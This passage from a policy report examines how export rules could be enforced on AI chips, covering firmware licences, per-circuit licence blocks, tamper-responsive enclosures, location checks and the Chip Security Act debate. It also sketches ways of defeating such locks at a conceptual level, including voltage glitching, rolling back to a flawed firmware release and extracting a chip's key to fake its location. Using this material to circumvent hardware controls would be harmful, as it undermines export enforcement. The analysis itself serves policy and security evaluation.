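Another commenter on Hacker News argues that the Xbox One's protection did its job for Microsoft even though it eventually failed, because a console maker can be satisfied with protection that lasts until its games stop selling. A rule enforced on an AI chip, by contrast, has to hold for as long as the chip is useful for the work the rule restricts, which may be years after the manufacturer has stopped selling the chip.

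The people who would attack an AI chip also differ from Gaasedelen, who says he wants to help people repair and preserve old consoles and explained his method in an hour-long talk. A covert project would keep its method secret. The table can't include breaks that were kept private, and some certainly existed, because Team-Xecuter was about to sell a Switch exploit before anyone published the flaw. Each figure is therefore the longest that a lock can have lasted, and a break of an AI chip under a government rule might never become public.

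A state could also search much faster. At AMD's 3.14 seconds per attempt, a million attempts would take 36 days on one test board and less than nine hours on 100. At the H20's price, 100 chips would cost $1.23 million, and the project would recover most of that because voltage glitches seldom damage anything. A state laboratory may also have ion beams and lasers, and it can try to steal the chip's design or hire someone who worked on it. Gaasedelen spent much of his time working out what the ROM was doing, which a stolen design would reveal.

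AI accelerators may be harder to glitch than the chips attacked so far. The successful attacks in this section were on chips whose makers had not planned for glitching or, in the case of the 2013 Xbox One, had not yet turned on the detectors. Nobody has publicly defeated the later Xbox models, which use detectors and a second processor and draw on lessons from the first design. An accelerator is also harder to work on than a console. Ruining one costs far more, and an attacker who modifies 10,000 boards needs them to run together for weeks without the extra wiring making them unreliable.

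The Xbox One's record suggests that a company as careful with the boot ROM as Microsoft was could probably keep hobbyists out of an AI chip for most of its useful life. There is almost no evidence in that record about how long the same chip would hold out against a well-funded laboratory with a reason to start on the first day. A regulator could get some by paying independent laboratories to attack the chip before it goes on sale and publishing the hours and money each attempt took.

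### AI in the search for flaws

Gaasedelen used AI extensively, according to the blog The CyberSec Guru. It helped him write emulators, programs that imitate the boot ROM and the hardware around it, so he could try out an attack and watch its effects without a lot of test equipment. The blog doesn't report how much time this saved or which AI systems he used.

The other evidence concerns bugs in code. AI agents found most of the material for the 64 confirmed bugs in Caliptra and its sister projects, and Hajhamid's agent developed the Switch 2 jailbreak on a test rig where it could restart the consoles itself. These cases show that AI now does useful work on firmware, including firmware written by security specialists. There is no comparison with what the same people would have done without AI, so the cases can't be used to estimate how much faster AI made the work.

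AI probably shortens some parts of a glitching attack much more than others. It can read code, write an emulator and suggest which instruction to disturb, the kind of work that took up much of Gaasedelen's two years. It can't make a board restart in less than three seconds, but it might reduce the number of restarts by choosing better settings to try. Hajhamid's rig suggests that an agent could run this search overnight without supervision, though neither he nor Gaasedelen reports having used one for that.

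AI could also help a manufacturer write such an emulator before the design goes to the factory, and test how the boot ROM behaves if any one instruction fails. The Xbox One's ROM has 19 kilobytes of code, so a computer could try skipping each instruction in turn. Bliss needed two faults in the same start, and a ROM with 10,000 instructions would have about 50 million pairs to test. That is still feasible if each test takes a fraction of a second and the program runs on many machines, although a voltage dip can have effects other than skipped instructions.

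## Designs for enforcing licences on AI chips, 2024 to 2026

In late 2023 the US Department of Commerce, which restricts exports of AI chips to China, asked for technical ideas to support its rules. In January 2024 two American research institutes published designs for chips that stop working properly without a government's permission.

CNAS proposed a hardened security module on every high-end AI chip. The module would block the chip unless it had an up-to-date operating licence, which the manufacturer or a regulator would renew periodically, much like a product key for commercial software. The security needed depends on how far owners would go to cheat, and CNAS considers three settings. In a minimally adversarial setting, few owners would go to much trouble to cheat, and a firmware licence on existing chips might be enough. In a covertly adversarial setting, owners would cheat if they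 expected to get away with it, so tampering should at least leave signs that an inspector can see. In an openly adversarial setting, owners don't care whether they are caught, so the chip itself has to withstand their attacks. CNAS estimated that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to build adequate hardware security.

Kulp and colleagues at RAND, a policy research institute, described a similar licence, called Offline Licensing. According to Ansari's summary of their report, an unlicensed chip would run at 1 per cent of its normal performance instead of stopping. A smuggler's 10,000 chips would do the work of 100 licensed ones. A lawful owner whose licence had lapsed could still start the machine and fix the problem.

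RAND's other main proposal, Fixed Set, would let a chip exchange data quickly only with a pre-approved group of chips. One suggested limit on traffic outside the group is one gigabyte per second, which may be too high to prevent training across several groups. A model with 10 billion parameters, at two bytes each, is 20 gigabytes and would take 20 seconds to send at that speed. Ansari cites a training run whose machines synchronised only once every 38 minutes, so a 20-second transfer each time would take up less than 1 per cent of the run. Nobody knows yet whether training with such infrequent synchronisation can work for the largest models.

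In a blog post, struct (2024) compared both institutes' proposals to digital rights management, the technology that stops customers from copying films and games. The methods are much the same, so the history of game consoles is relevant. RAND itself warned that the H100's existing security features do not protect the GPU's operation from physical attack.

### A licence in firmware

Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design*, worked out the simplest version of Offline Licensing in detail. The licence is a small file with three entries: the number of clock cycles it allows, the identity number of the chip it is for, and a number of its own. The regulator signs the file, and the chip handles it as follows:

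1. After secure boot, the firmware looks for a licence in the chip's permanent memory.
2. It checks that the licence names this chip, that its number is higher than that of any licence the chip has already used, that the allowance is reasonable (not negative, for example), and that the signature matches the regulator's public key.
3. It records the licence's number as used and adds the allowance to a meter.
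4. The chip works normally while the meter counts down.
5. When the meter reaches zero, the chip halts and looks for another licence. If it finds none, it sends an error message and refuses to compute.

Petrie's example licence allows 10¹⁵ clock cycles, which last 11.6 days at one gigahertz (a billion cycles a second) and 5.8 days at two gigahertz. Slowing the clock makes the licence last longer but provides no extra computing.

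Petrie and Aarne put the H100's peak speed at 1.98 × 10¹⁵ simple eight-bit operations per second, so a licence that lasts 5.8 days at that speed permits about 10²¹ operations. Ten thousand chips using one licence each could reach 10²⁵, the amount of training computation above which the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk. Real training runs fall well short of peak speed, but a regulator that wanted to interrupt a large run midway would probably still have to issue smaller licences.

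If the record of used licences is in ordinary flash memory, the owner can save a copy, use a licence, restore the copy and use the licence again. Signing the record doesn't prevent this, because the old copy has a valid signature too. Petrie would therefore prefer to record used licences in spare fuses, which nobody can reset, but a chip may have only tens or hundreds of those. With 100 spare fuses and one fuse per licence, each licence would have to last about 18 days to cover five years. The design also discards any unused allowance when the power goes off, so every restart uses up another licence and another fuse. Larger licences would save fuses, but a smuggled chip would then run for longer before it stopped.

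If there is no suitable memory, Petrie suggests that the chip send the regulator a request containing random data each time it starts, and accept only a reply to that request. The chip then needs no record of old licences, but its owner has to contact the regulator after every restart.

Petrie rates two hardware features as highly important: firmware verification with rollback protection, and permanent memory that is difficult to alter, which also holds the chip's identity number. Three others are of medium importance:

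- attestation of the rollback counter and of licence use,
- duplicate meters whose readings the chip can compare,
- packaging that reveals or resists tampering.

If the meters' readings differ, the chip has to penalise the owner, for example by discarding the rest of the licence, or the comparison has no effect.

Petrie infers from an Nvidia product brief that the H100 has the highly important features. But according to the brief, firmware verification and rollback protection are provided by a device that checks the GPU's firmware before letting the GPU start. This device is apparently the external Microchip controller, so the brief is weaker evidence that the H100 could enforce a rule that has to run inside the GPU. Petrie also acknowledges that nobody outside Nvidia knows how much protected memory is free.

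### Why one flawed release is enough

Rollback protection rejects firmware only if its version number is lower than the chip's counter. Suppose version 10 introduces the licence rule, version 11 has a bug that lets an owner escape it, and version 12 fixes the bug. If a chip's counter is at 12, it accepts only version 12 of these three. If the counter is still at 11, the chip accepts versions 11 and 12, and the owner can load version 11 at every start for as long as the chip works. If the counter has stayed at 9 since the chip left the factory, the chip also accepts version 9, which has no licence rule.

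The manufacturer therefore has to get every release right, because the owner can exploit a single mistake on a chip that was last updated before the fix. Petrie recommends testing each release thoroughly, rewarding people who report bugs privately, and using outside testers, since the manufacturer has an interest in keeping costs down.

Petrie guesses that a proof of concept would take three months and a robust version six months. Counting cycles is probably simpler than recognising a particular kind of work, as Nvidia's mining limiter had to do. These are an outsider's estimates, because chip companies publish little about their firmware.

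Such a licence could stop thieves, resellers and ordinary companies from using chips without approval. It might not stop a project with the equipment and patience for glitching, because the project would need to defeat only one signature check each time a chip starts.

### Thousands of circuits, each with its own licence

Petrie's 2025 design removes the single target for attackers by spreading enforcement across thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, in each AI chip. Each block would do a simple but necessary part of the chip's work, such as adding numbers or directing data left or right. It would also have an allowance of operations, which is zero whenever the power comes on. To get more, the block generates a random number, which the owner sends to the regulator, and the regulator returns a signed licence valid only for that number. The block checks the signature with a public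 key built into its wiring and increases its allowance. It then subtracts one for every operation it performs and stops working when the allowance reaches zero.

A chip that adds incorrectly or misdirects data produces nonsense, so an attacker would have to defeat most of the blocks without damaging the work they do. Petrie compares the design to a dead man's switch because the chip stops by itself when licences stop arriving.

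The blocks would take up little space. Petrie cites a signature circuit with about 9,000 logic gates, or roughly 36,000 transistors, and allows 40,000 transistors for each block. Ten thousand blocks would need 400 million transistors, which is 0.5 per cent of the H100's 80 billion.

Ansari thinks 40,000 transistors per block is too tight once designers add glitch detectors and defences against attackers who infer secrets from a circuit's power use. The defences against power analysis matter less than Ansari suggests, because Petrie's main design stores no secret. Glitch detectors would be necessary, but even if every block were five times as large, the blocks would together make up only 2.5 per cent of the chip. Petrie raises a stronger objection, which is that laying out thousands of extra circuits within a fast processor complicates its design, and a fault in them could stop lawful customers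 from working.

### The chance of a repeated number

The random numbers prevent an owner from reusing licences. An old licence would work again only if a block happened to generate a number that the regulator had already approved. Petrie estimates this chance from the number of licences issued over five years, assuming 1,000 blocks per chip, a million chips and two licences per block per day:

1,000 × 1,000,000 × 2 × 5 × 365 = 3.65 × 10¹²

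The paper gives the result as 36 × 10¹², ten times the correct figure of 3.6 × 10¹². Each random number has 128 bits, so there are 2¹²⁸ (about 3.4 × 10³⁸) possible values. The chance that a new number matches an old one is therefore about 1.1 × 10⁻²⁶, not the published 10⁻²⁵. The published figures are correct for 10,000 blocks per chip, the number Petrie uses to estimate the area.

The error makes no practical difference. Suppose an attacker had every licence ever issued and ran 10,000 chips, each with 10,000 blocks, for five years, with every block generating a new number every second. The chance of even one match would be about two in a billion, and a match would unlock only one block for the length of one licence.

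This assumes that the numbers are random. Sony's signing software repeated a number that should have been different every time, and a faulty or manipulated generator could repeat numbers here too. If only 40 of the 128 bits varied and the rest were the same in every block, there would be about 1.1 × 10¹² possible numbers, fewer than the licences issued. An attacker with a large collection of old licences could then expect to find matches. Petrie suggests mixing several sources of randomness in each block and giving some blocks a permanent counter instead. The counter would need about 2,000 write-once bits for daily licences over five years.

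### What the owner would attack instead

An owner gains nothing by replacing the firmware in this design, so enforcing the rule depends instead on the chip's layout and the regulator's private key.

The chip must be laid out so that every useful path through it passes through several blocks. Otherwise, an owner can rewrite a program to use only the unguarded paths. Petrie proposes that auditors inspect the layout, then take apart and photograph a sample of finished chips to check that nobody altered the design before manufacture. This check may be difficult to carry out. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists comparing a scanned chip with its original design among the problems that still need research.

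Having thousands of blocks also protects against some attacks much better than others. Disabling 5,000 blocks by cutting and joining wires with an ion beam would take about 35 days of continuous work on each chip, at ten minutes per edit, and Petrie notes that the most common of these machines are too coarse for the smallest modern circuits. But if all the blocks share a design flaw, the same attack works on every one of them. A voltage dip also reaches many blocks at once, so Petrie proposes that they run their checks at different, random times. Petrie would also use several kinds of block, including one without any cryptography. This block and the regulator would hold the same 10,000 secret bits, and the block would request a different selection of 50 each time.

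The private key is the more worrying target because anyone who stole it could issue unlimited licences. The matching public key is part of the wiring, so nobody could replace it in chips already made. Petrie recommends hardware security modules, separate keys for different batches of chips, and requiring several parties to approve each use of a key.

A million chips with 10,000 blocks each, at two licences per block per day, would need 20 billion signatures a day, or about 230,000 a second. At that rate, a regulator couldn't keep its signing key offline and gather several people for each signature, as Google does for Titan's firmware. It would need machines that signed all day, and an intruder who took control of them could issue licences. Letting one signature cover many blocks would reduce the load, but the published design has a separate licence for every random number.

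Losing the key would be as bad as leaking it, since every chip that relied on it would permanently stop working. Petrie suggests licences that last for days, so that a broken network connection does not halt the chips. A power cut, however, resets every allowance to zero, so a data centre would need new licences before it could resume work. For centres with no internet connection, Petrie mentions satellite links or carrying the data by hand.

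Some operators may also object to sending unexplained random data out of a secure building. Petrie puts the amount at about 10 kilobytes, but 10,000 blocks with a 16-byte number each would send 160 kilobytes per chip.

### A separate processor that watches the chip

A licence circuit can allow or block work, but it can't identify what the work is. In 2024 a group of researchers proposed a more ambitious design called flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEG. *flex HEGs memo* (2024) required that there be no technically viable way to bypass the check, even by highly sophisticated physical tampering, without permanently ruining the device. It also required that the people in charge be able to change the rules without changing the hardware. *Interim Report* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) presented the idea as a tool for international agreements on AI.

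FlexHEG seals the accelerator in an enclosure with a guarantee processor that checks what the accelerator is doing. In the version that Petrie and Aarne favour, all data entering or leaving the accelerator passes through this processor. The processor can then detect which accelerators are working together, which matters because a single chip's work in a huge training run looks like ordinary matrix multiplication. It can also encrypt the data so that only approved accelerators can read it. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting all the traffic on an H100's fast links to other GPUs would take computing power equal to about 3 per cent of the chip's own.

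A company other than Nvidia could build the guarantee processor into a replacement for the server's network card. This would avoid waiting for Nvidia to redesign its chips. Amazon already replaces the network cards in some Nvidia systems with its own. But a part added later is easier to remove, and a smuggler could divert accelerators before it was fitted.

An update can correct the guarantee processor's rules, but everything depends on that one processor, including the list of people who may approve updates. Petrie and Aarne suggest using three processors from different manufacturers and following the majority, which would protect against a back door in any one of them. The arrangement would do little against an attacker who got inside the enclosure and could reach all three.

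### Enclosures that respond to tampering

A tamper-responsive enclosure typically has a fine mesh of conducting wire in its walls. Drilling or cutting changes the mesh's electrical properties, and a battery keeps the sensors running when the main power is off. Other sensors can detect unusual temperatures, radiation, laser light and voltage changes.

Commercial devices of this kind protect secret keys, so they can respond to tampering by erasing them. Erasing keys isn't enough to enforce a licence, because an accelerator can do arithmetic without them. Petrie and Aarne consider encrypting the chip's firmware with a key that tampering would destroy, but a single leaked copy of the firmware would defeat this protection on every chip. They therefore discuss ways of destroying the accelerator: charged capacitors that send too much voltage through it, write-once bits that permanently disable its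 circuits, or a thin layer of material that burns at high temperature.

Some evidence suggests that good enclosures work. Four devices, made by IBM and a company called Private Machines, held the highest rating under the American FIPS 140 standard when Petrie and Aarne wrote, and nobody had publicly broken any of them. Researchers had broken an older IBM model. These devices are security processors, which are much easier to seal than an AI accelerator. Nvidia's B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts of heat, so an enclosure around it must let cooling air or liquid through but keep probes out.

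An enclosure that holds a whole rack needs less redesign than a smaller one, but nobody should open it for repairs. If each accelerator had a 3 per cent chance of failing in a year (an invented figure), a sealed box of eight would have a 22 per cent chance of at least one failure, and a rack of 72 would have an 89 per cent chance. Manufacturers could include spare accelerators at extra cost. If false alarms caused one enclosure in a thousand to destroy its accelerator each year, the owners of 100,000 chips would lose 100 of them, worth $1.2 million at the H20's price.

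Petrie and Aarne think that states can probably defeat even the best current enclosures, but they find it hard to estimate the cost of opening each additional device. That cost matters most for a covert project, which might afford a few million dollars to open one enclosure but not to repeat the work 10,000 times.

### Seals and inspections

A tamper-evident enclosure only has to show that someone has opened it, so it needs neither a battery nor a means of destroying the chip. Petrie and Aarne point to the seals and round-the-clock cameras that inspectors use to monitor nuclear material. Most data centres already have cameras. Some Cold War seals can apparently be opened without leaving a trace, but tampering with a large share of a data centre's accelerators would be hard to hide.

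Inspectors need to check more chips to catch cheating on a smaller scale. If an owner has altered one chip in a hundred, a random sample of 30 has only a 26 per cent chance of including an altered one, and a sample of about 300 is needed to raise that chance to 95 per cent. If inspectors recognise only half of the altered chips they examine, they need to check about 600. Small-scale cheating is easy to miss, but an owner who wants to train a large model has to alter thousands of chips.

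A greater weakness is that an owner could open the enclosures the day after an inspection and finish a two-month training run before the next one. Inspectors would discover the tampering only after the model had been trained. Petrie and Aarne therefore consider tamper evidence sufficient for checking what an owner has done, but think that relying on a promise about future use requires an enclosure that disables the chip when opened.

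A regulator could combine inspections with licensing by refusing further licences for any chip that inspectors found missing or damaged. This would work well against an owner who had resold chips to a smuggler, provided the buyer couldn't break the licence lock.

### Prototypes and tests

Little working hardware has been publicly documented. Fist (2024) describes a November 2023 demonstration by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, and the security company Mithril. It used the security module of an Intel processor to restrict unauthorised use of an AI model. This was a useful demonstration of licensing software, but it locked a model, not an accelerator. Petrie and Aarne mention a FlexHEG prototype that takes detailed measurements of an accelerator's power use. Measuring power can help check what a chip has done, but doesn't by itself restrict what the chip can do.

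Ansari's April 2026 review of 20 governance mechanisms rates both the embedded off-switches and FlexHEG as needing research and development, a category for plausible ideas without working prototypes. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published an independent attack on a complete AI chip with any of these locks, presumably because nobody outside a chip company has had one to attack. In January 2024, CNAS recommended that the US government offer a public prize for finding flaws in the security features of existing AI chips. In December 2024, it was still calling for direct government funding of the research and for export rules that would reward companies for adding such features.

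Baker and colleagues, who reviewed the literature and interviewed 18 experts, are more hopeful about the long term than the present. They could outline a plausible solution to every problem they identified. But they expect both built-in chip features and external monitoring devices to be open to circumvention until research makes substantial progress, and they note that many of the technologies don't yet exist or haven't been seriously tested. They also worry that a country may have no reason to trust a security feature designed by a company in a rival country. Their alternatives include whistleblower programmes and staff interviews, which need no new hardware, but whose effectiveness depends on the participants' loyalty and how well they can lie.

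The delay may be long even if the research succeeds. Ansari notes that CNAS expected the new chips to take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become sufficiently widespread. If the chip companies had started in January 2024, the chips would have reached that point between mid-2029 and the beginning of 2032. Ansari worries that by the time such chips are common, advanced chipmaking may no longer be limited to a few companies that governments can easily regulate.

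### Which attackers each design could stop

The table compares the designs against three kinds of owner. One of these, the covert project, is the billion-dollar project in Petrie's scenario. No test results are available, so the entries are judgements based on the published designs and the record of earlier locks.

| Design | Owner without specialist equipment | Covert project | State that attacks openly |
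|---|---|---|---|
| Licence in firmware | Probably stopped, unless a signed release has a usable bug | Delayed at best | Not stopped |
| Thousands of licence circuits | Stopped if the layout leaves no way round them | Possibly stopped, if the key stays secret and the blocks share no flaw | Uncertain |
| Guarantee processor in a tamper-responsive enclosure | Stopped if its software is sound | Possibly stopped, if the enclosure is costly to open each time | Probably not stopped |
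| Tamper-evident seals with inspections | Deterred | Deterred only where inspectors can find the chips | Detected but not stopped |

Ansari argues that even states could not economically edit or probe thousands of chips one at a time, and that sabotage during design or manufacture is the more serious danger. The argument is convincing for attacks that must be repeated on each chip. But a state laboratory might take one chip apart and find a flaw that works on all the others, much as Katze did with the Tegra X2.

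Ansari concludes that governments should aim to ensure that inspectors can detect tampering, as in nuclear monitoring, rather than to make chips that nobody can break. That standard is realistic for countries that have signed an agreement and admit inspectors. It doesn't help with smuggled chips, which the Department of Commerce wanted technical help to address, because their owners will not let anyone inspect them.

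## The dispute over putting government rules in chips, 2025 and 2026

While researchers were designing chips that stop without a licence, the US Congress took up a milder measure. In May 2025 Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who had earlier designed computer chips as a physicist, told Reuters that he planned a bill under which regulators would check that exported AI chips stayed where their export licences allowed, and chips without a proper licence would not start. According to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025), eight lawmakers from both parties introduced the Chip Security Act in the House on 15 May. It included the location checks but not the block on starting unlicensed chips.

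A location check is a reporting function. The chip sends information and keeps working, and someone else has to act on the report. Only a disabling function, such as refusing to start, is an on-chip rule. The two kinds of function raise different objections, but both sides have often argued as if they were the same.

### What the Chip Security Act requires and excludes

The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed the Chip Security Act in March 2026. According to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*, the bill's supporters cited a committee report that the Chinese company DeepSeek had used restricted Nvidia chips. In June, Bill Huizenga, its Republican sponsor, offered a revised text as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century.

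Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, gives the Commerce Department one year to require a "chip security mechanism" for every advanced AI chip that goes abroad. The mechanism must reliably show whether someone has illegally diverted the chip to a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. The department can choose among several methods:

- regular inspections or inventories at the place where the chips should be,
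- regular confirmation from a trusted company, usually American, that it still controls all its chips,
- signals between the chip and a trusted server that show roughly how far away the chip is,
- any other method that gives the department enough confidence.

Only the signals need trustworthy firmware in the chip. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) objects that "periodic" inspections need not be unannounced, so an owner could prepare for them. Rehman also quotes the March text, which required verification "to the maximum extent practicable". The June text requires verification only as far as the Commerce Department recommends.

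The requirement does not cover chips inside the United States, chips not meant for data centres, or ordinary CPUs. It applies to chips already abroad only if someone sends them to another country or transfers them within the same country. The department also does not have to require location checks that involve physical changes to the hardware.

The June text states that nothing in it may be "construed to direct" the department to require mechanisms that may hinder a chip's functionality, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". A kill switch turns a chip off remotely, and geofencing makes it refuse to work outside a permitted area. The bill therefore doesn't oblige the department to require either mechanism, but it doesn't clearly stop the department from choosing to. *The Chip Security Act*, a defence of the bill by the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, overstates this protection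 when it claims that the bill explicitly forbids these mechanisms.

This could matter later because the department must also study further methods within two years, including ways to prevent "unauthorized use" of chips, and may then make them compulsory. A licence that a chip needs in order to run would fit that description. A court might still read the clause on kill switches as a limit on what the department can require, since Congress evidently didn't want the act to lead to kill switches. But Congress could easily have prohibited them outright, which weakens that reading.

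According to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy, the 2025 Senate version explicitly called for a study of ways to "modify the functionality" of illegally acquired chips. The June text instead calls for an estimate of what it would cost to defeat each mechanism at scale.

By November 2026 the Senate's version of the defence bill included the Chip Security Act, although the Trump administration had not endorsed it, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). On 3 December Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval the act needed to go into the final package. Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that the act had changed little in negotiations. Congress had not yet published the final text or voted on it. If the act becomes law in late December, the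 final rule will be due by the end of 2027.

### Nvidia, China and the chip industry

In the summer of 2025, Chinese officials summoned Nvidia's executives and questioned them about the security of the company's chips. Kaohoon International's *Nvidia Urges US Lawmakers to Drop Absurd Chip-Tracking Mandates amid Chinese Scrutiny* linked the meeting to the American proposals for tracking chips. Soon afterwards, Nvidia published a blog post in English and Chinese denying that its chips contained backdoors (hidden ways into a system), kill switches, or spyware.

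The post was also aimed at Washington. In it, Nvidia's chief security officer argued that building such functions into chips "would be a gift to hackers" (quoted in Freedom Bunker's *He Wants This To Go Fast*, 2026). The two disputes raised the same problem for Nvidia, because foreign customers who suspect that Washington can control a chip may buy a different one. Chinese customers can't easily check Nvidia's denial, since much of the firmware is closed and only Nvidia can sign it.

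The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), by a former congressman, offers a warning from 1998, when he voted to put commercial satellites under the same export rules as missiles and foreign manufacturers responded by selling satellites without American parts. He also notes that Huawei shipped 572,000 AI accelerators in China in the first half of 2026, up from just over 300,000 a year earlier. But no chip-security law was in force in either period, and he puts much of the blame on earlier export controls.

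Supporters think location checks could increase exports, since a government that can tell where chips are has less reason to ban sales to whole regions. Huizenga's text calls for the Commerce Department to suggest where it could relax controls for chips with a security mechanism. It also lets the department waive the requirements if they unduly burden American companies and if other export powers aren't enough to deal with foreign competition.

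Nvidia's position on whether the checks are possible is less clear. Former congressional staffers told Semafor, in a report relayed by Freedom Bunker, that in 2025 Nvidia called location tracking easy to fake and impossible without entirely new technology. Foster says Nvidia's representatives privately told him they could do it, though they never put this in writing. Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment on his account, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026).

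If Nvidia meant that it could locate honest customers' chips but couldn't catch a smuggler who faked the location, these accounts conflict less than they seem to.

### What a location check needs from firmware

Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes the method that supporters favour. A server at a known location sends the chip a question, the chip signs its answer with its own secret key, and the server measures how long the round trip takes. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip whose answer arrives after 4 milliseconds is at most 600 kilometres away. A chip smuggled to Shenzhen would take at least about 17 milliseconds to answer a server in Kuala Lumpur, roughly 2,500 kilometres away.

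The owner can delay the answer, but this only makes the chip seem further away. Making it seem closer would require someone near the server to have the chip's key. If the owner could load altered firmware that revealed this key, a cheap computer in Kuala Lumpur could answer for the chip in Shenzhen. The location check therefore depends on both secure boot and the hardware that protects the key.

Supporters argue that the bill would only use existing technology for another purpose. Petrie told Transformer that Nvidia's documentation shows the necessary key is already in its chips, and researchers have demonstrated location checks on the H100. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a research group, estimates that the firmware update might cost less than a million dollars and that the system would need 100 to 500 servers at about $25,000 a year each. The servers would therefore cost $2.5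 million to $12.5 million a year. For comparison, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund cites an estimate that 140,000 chips worth $5 billion to $7 billion reached China illegally in 2024.

### Nvidia's own tool

In December 2025 Nvidia introduced Fleet Intelligence, optional software that lets customers monitor their chips and can show which country the chips are in. According to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026), an open-source program on the customer's server reads data from the chips and sends it to a service run by Nvidia. The program cannot change the chips' settings.

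On Blackwell and the newer Vera Rubin chips, the tool also uses attestation to confirm that each chip is genuine and correctly configured. Attestation depends on the chip's signed firmware and secret key, which supporters of the bill also want to use. On Hopper chips such as the H100, the tool apparently relies on the server program alone, even though the H100 supports attestation. An owner who controls the server could alter that program. Attestation doesn't prove where a chip is, and Nvidia has not explained how it will verify locations.

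On 30 November 2026, three days before the Senate hearing, Nvidia made its Fleet Intelligence tool compulsory for "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) quotes Nvidia as saying this would help against "possible smuggling and diversion". Nvidia also plans physical inspections. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that the tool covers more than 100,000 GPUs but that Nvidia has not announced any penalties.

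At the hearing, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged that computers containing the company's chips had been smuggled into China, but said Nvidia had never knowingly diverted any. He blamed a complicated supply chain, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). In 2025, he had said there was no evidence of diversion.

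### Whether a rule adds a new point of failure

The Center for Cybersecurity Policy warns that a flaw in the security mechanism could reveal where sensitive government computers are or let an attacker disable them. American and allied organisations use the same chips, so the flaw would affect them too.

Whoever holds Nvidia's signing key already has much of the power that opponents fear. An H100 accepts any resource manager firmware that Nvidia has signed, so Nvidia could release a version that stops the chip on a set date. It similarly used its control of drivers and firmware to limit cryptocurrency mining on its graphics cards. A government with authority over Nvidia could order it to restrict chips this way even if Congress passes no chip security law.

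But new firmware reaches a chip only if somebody installs it. An owner who distrusts a release can test it on one machine first or keep the old version, and a data centre without an internet connection receives nothing automatically. A built-in kill switch would bypass this protection, because anyone who stole its key could stop every chip the command could reach, without the owners' help. A remote kill switch is therefore a new point of failure, even though the maker's key was already dangerous.

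A renewable licence carries a different risk from a shutdown command, because the chip needs renewed permission to keep running. Someone who stole the regulator's licensing key could issue licences to smugglers but could not use it to stop anyone's chips. Lawful owners could lose the use of their chips if licences failed to arrive, either because the regulator's servers broke down or because a government withheld licences during an unrelated trade dispute.

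A firmware rule needs forced updates to retire versions with known flaws, but forcing owners to install updates also takes away some of their protection against a malicious release. Such rules therefore add risk even if, as supporters argue, the signing key already exists.

A location check adds much less risk than a disabling rule, because a chip that fails to answer keeps working. It can also leave the owner in control of the software, as the Center for AI Safety Action Fund stresses it would. A smuggler could switch the check off, but the missing answer would be a reason to investigate. A disabling rule can't leave the owner in control, because the owner could then switch it off and keep using the chip.

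Even a reporting function needs code that handles messages from a network, and a bug in that code might give an attacker wider access. The Action Fund's claim that location software could not disable a chip is true only if the software has no serious bugs or the chip gives it very few privileges.

Opponents also cite the Clipper chip, an encryption device that the US National Security Agency developed in 1993 with built-in access for the government. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, found a flaw that let users keep the encryption while shutting the government out. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy incorrectly says that the flaw allowed unauthorised access through this backdoor. Blaze's finding is better evidence that owners can escape a government's control than that outsiders can take it over.

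### What locked firmware costs owners

The owner of an H100 can't read much of its firmware, and can't fix mistakes in it or replace it. This is true even without a government rule, and it affects lawful owners most when the manufacturer stops supporting the product. Magic Leap's headsets would have become nearly useless when the company shut down its activation servers. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy worries that old AI chips would keep flaws in their security mechanisms, and notes that organisations already struggle with products their makers no longer support. Owners who could change the firmware could at least try to fix such flaws themselves.

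A government rule gives the manufacturer another reason to keep the lock, and could make it riskier to study the firmware. Under Huizenga's text, the Commerce Department may require reports of attempted tampering, though it must allow a reasonable time for someone to check or repair the mechanism. A university laboratory testing the mechanism for flaws might look much like a smuggler trying to disable it. A company that chose to confirm that it still controlled its chips would also have to repair them itself or directly supervise the repair, which would make it harder to use independent repair shops.

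Members of Congress have sympathised with a similar complaint from the armed forces. Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On ‘Right To Repair’ Reform* reports that both chambers' versions of the same defence bill would make it easier for the military to fix its own equipment, though the chairman of the House Armed Services Committee doubts that major reforms will survive. The comparison is loose, since repairing a vehicle doesn't usually remove a restriction the government wants to keep.

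### Open designs, audits and shared keys

Designers can meet some of the owners' demands without letting owners remove the rule. The manufacturer could publish the firmware's source code and exact build procedure. An owner could then build a copy and compare its hash with the one in the chip's attestation. If the hashes matched and the attestation was sound, the owner would know that the chip held the published code. Owners and foreign governments could then search the firmware for a hidden kill switch, though they could not search the circuits beneath it this way.

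Few owners have the staff to examine firmware, so outside auditors could do it for them. The auditors would need to check every release, because a harmful version can follow a harmless one, and urgent security fixes would leave them little time. A foreign buyer would find auditors from several countries more convincing than a company's own assurance. China's regulators might still not be satisfied, but they could check the auditors' findings.

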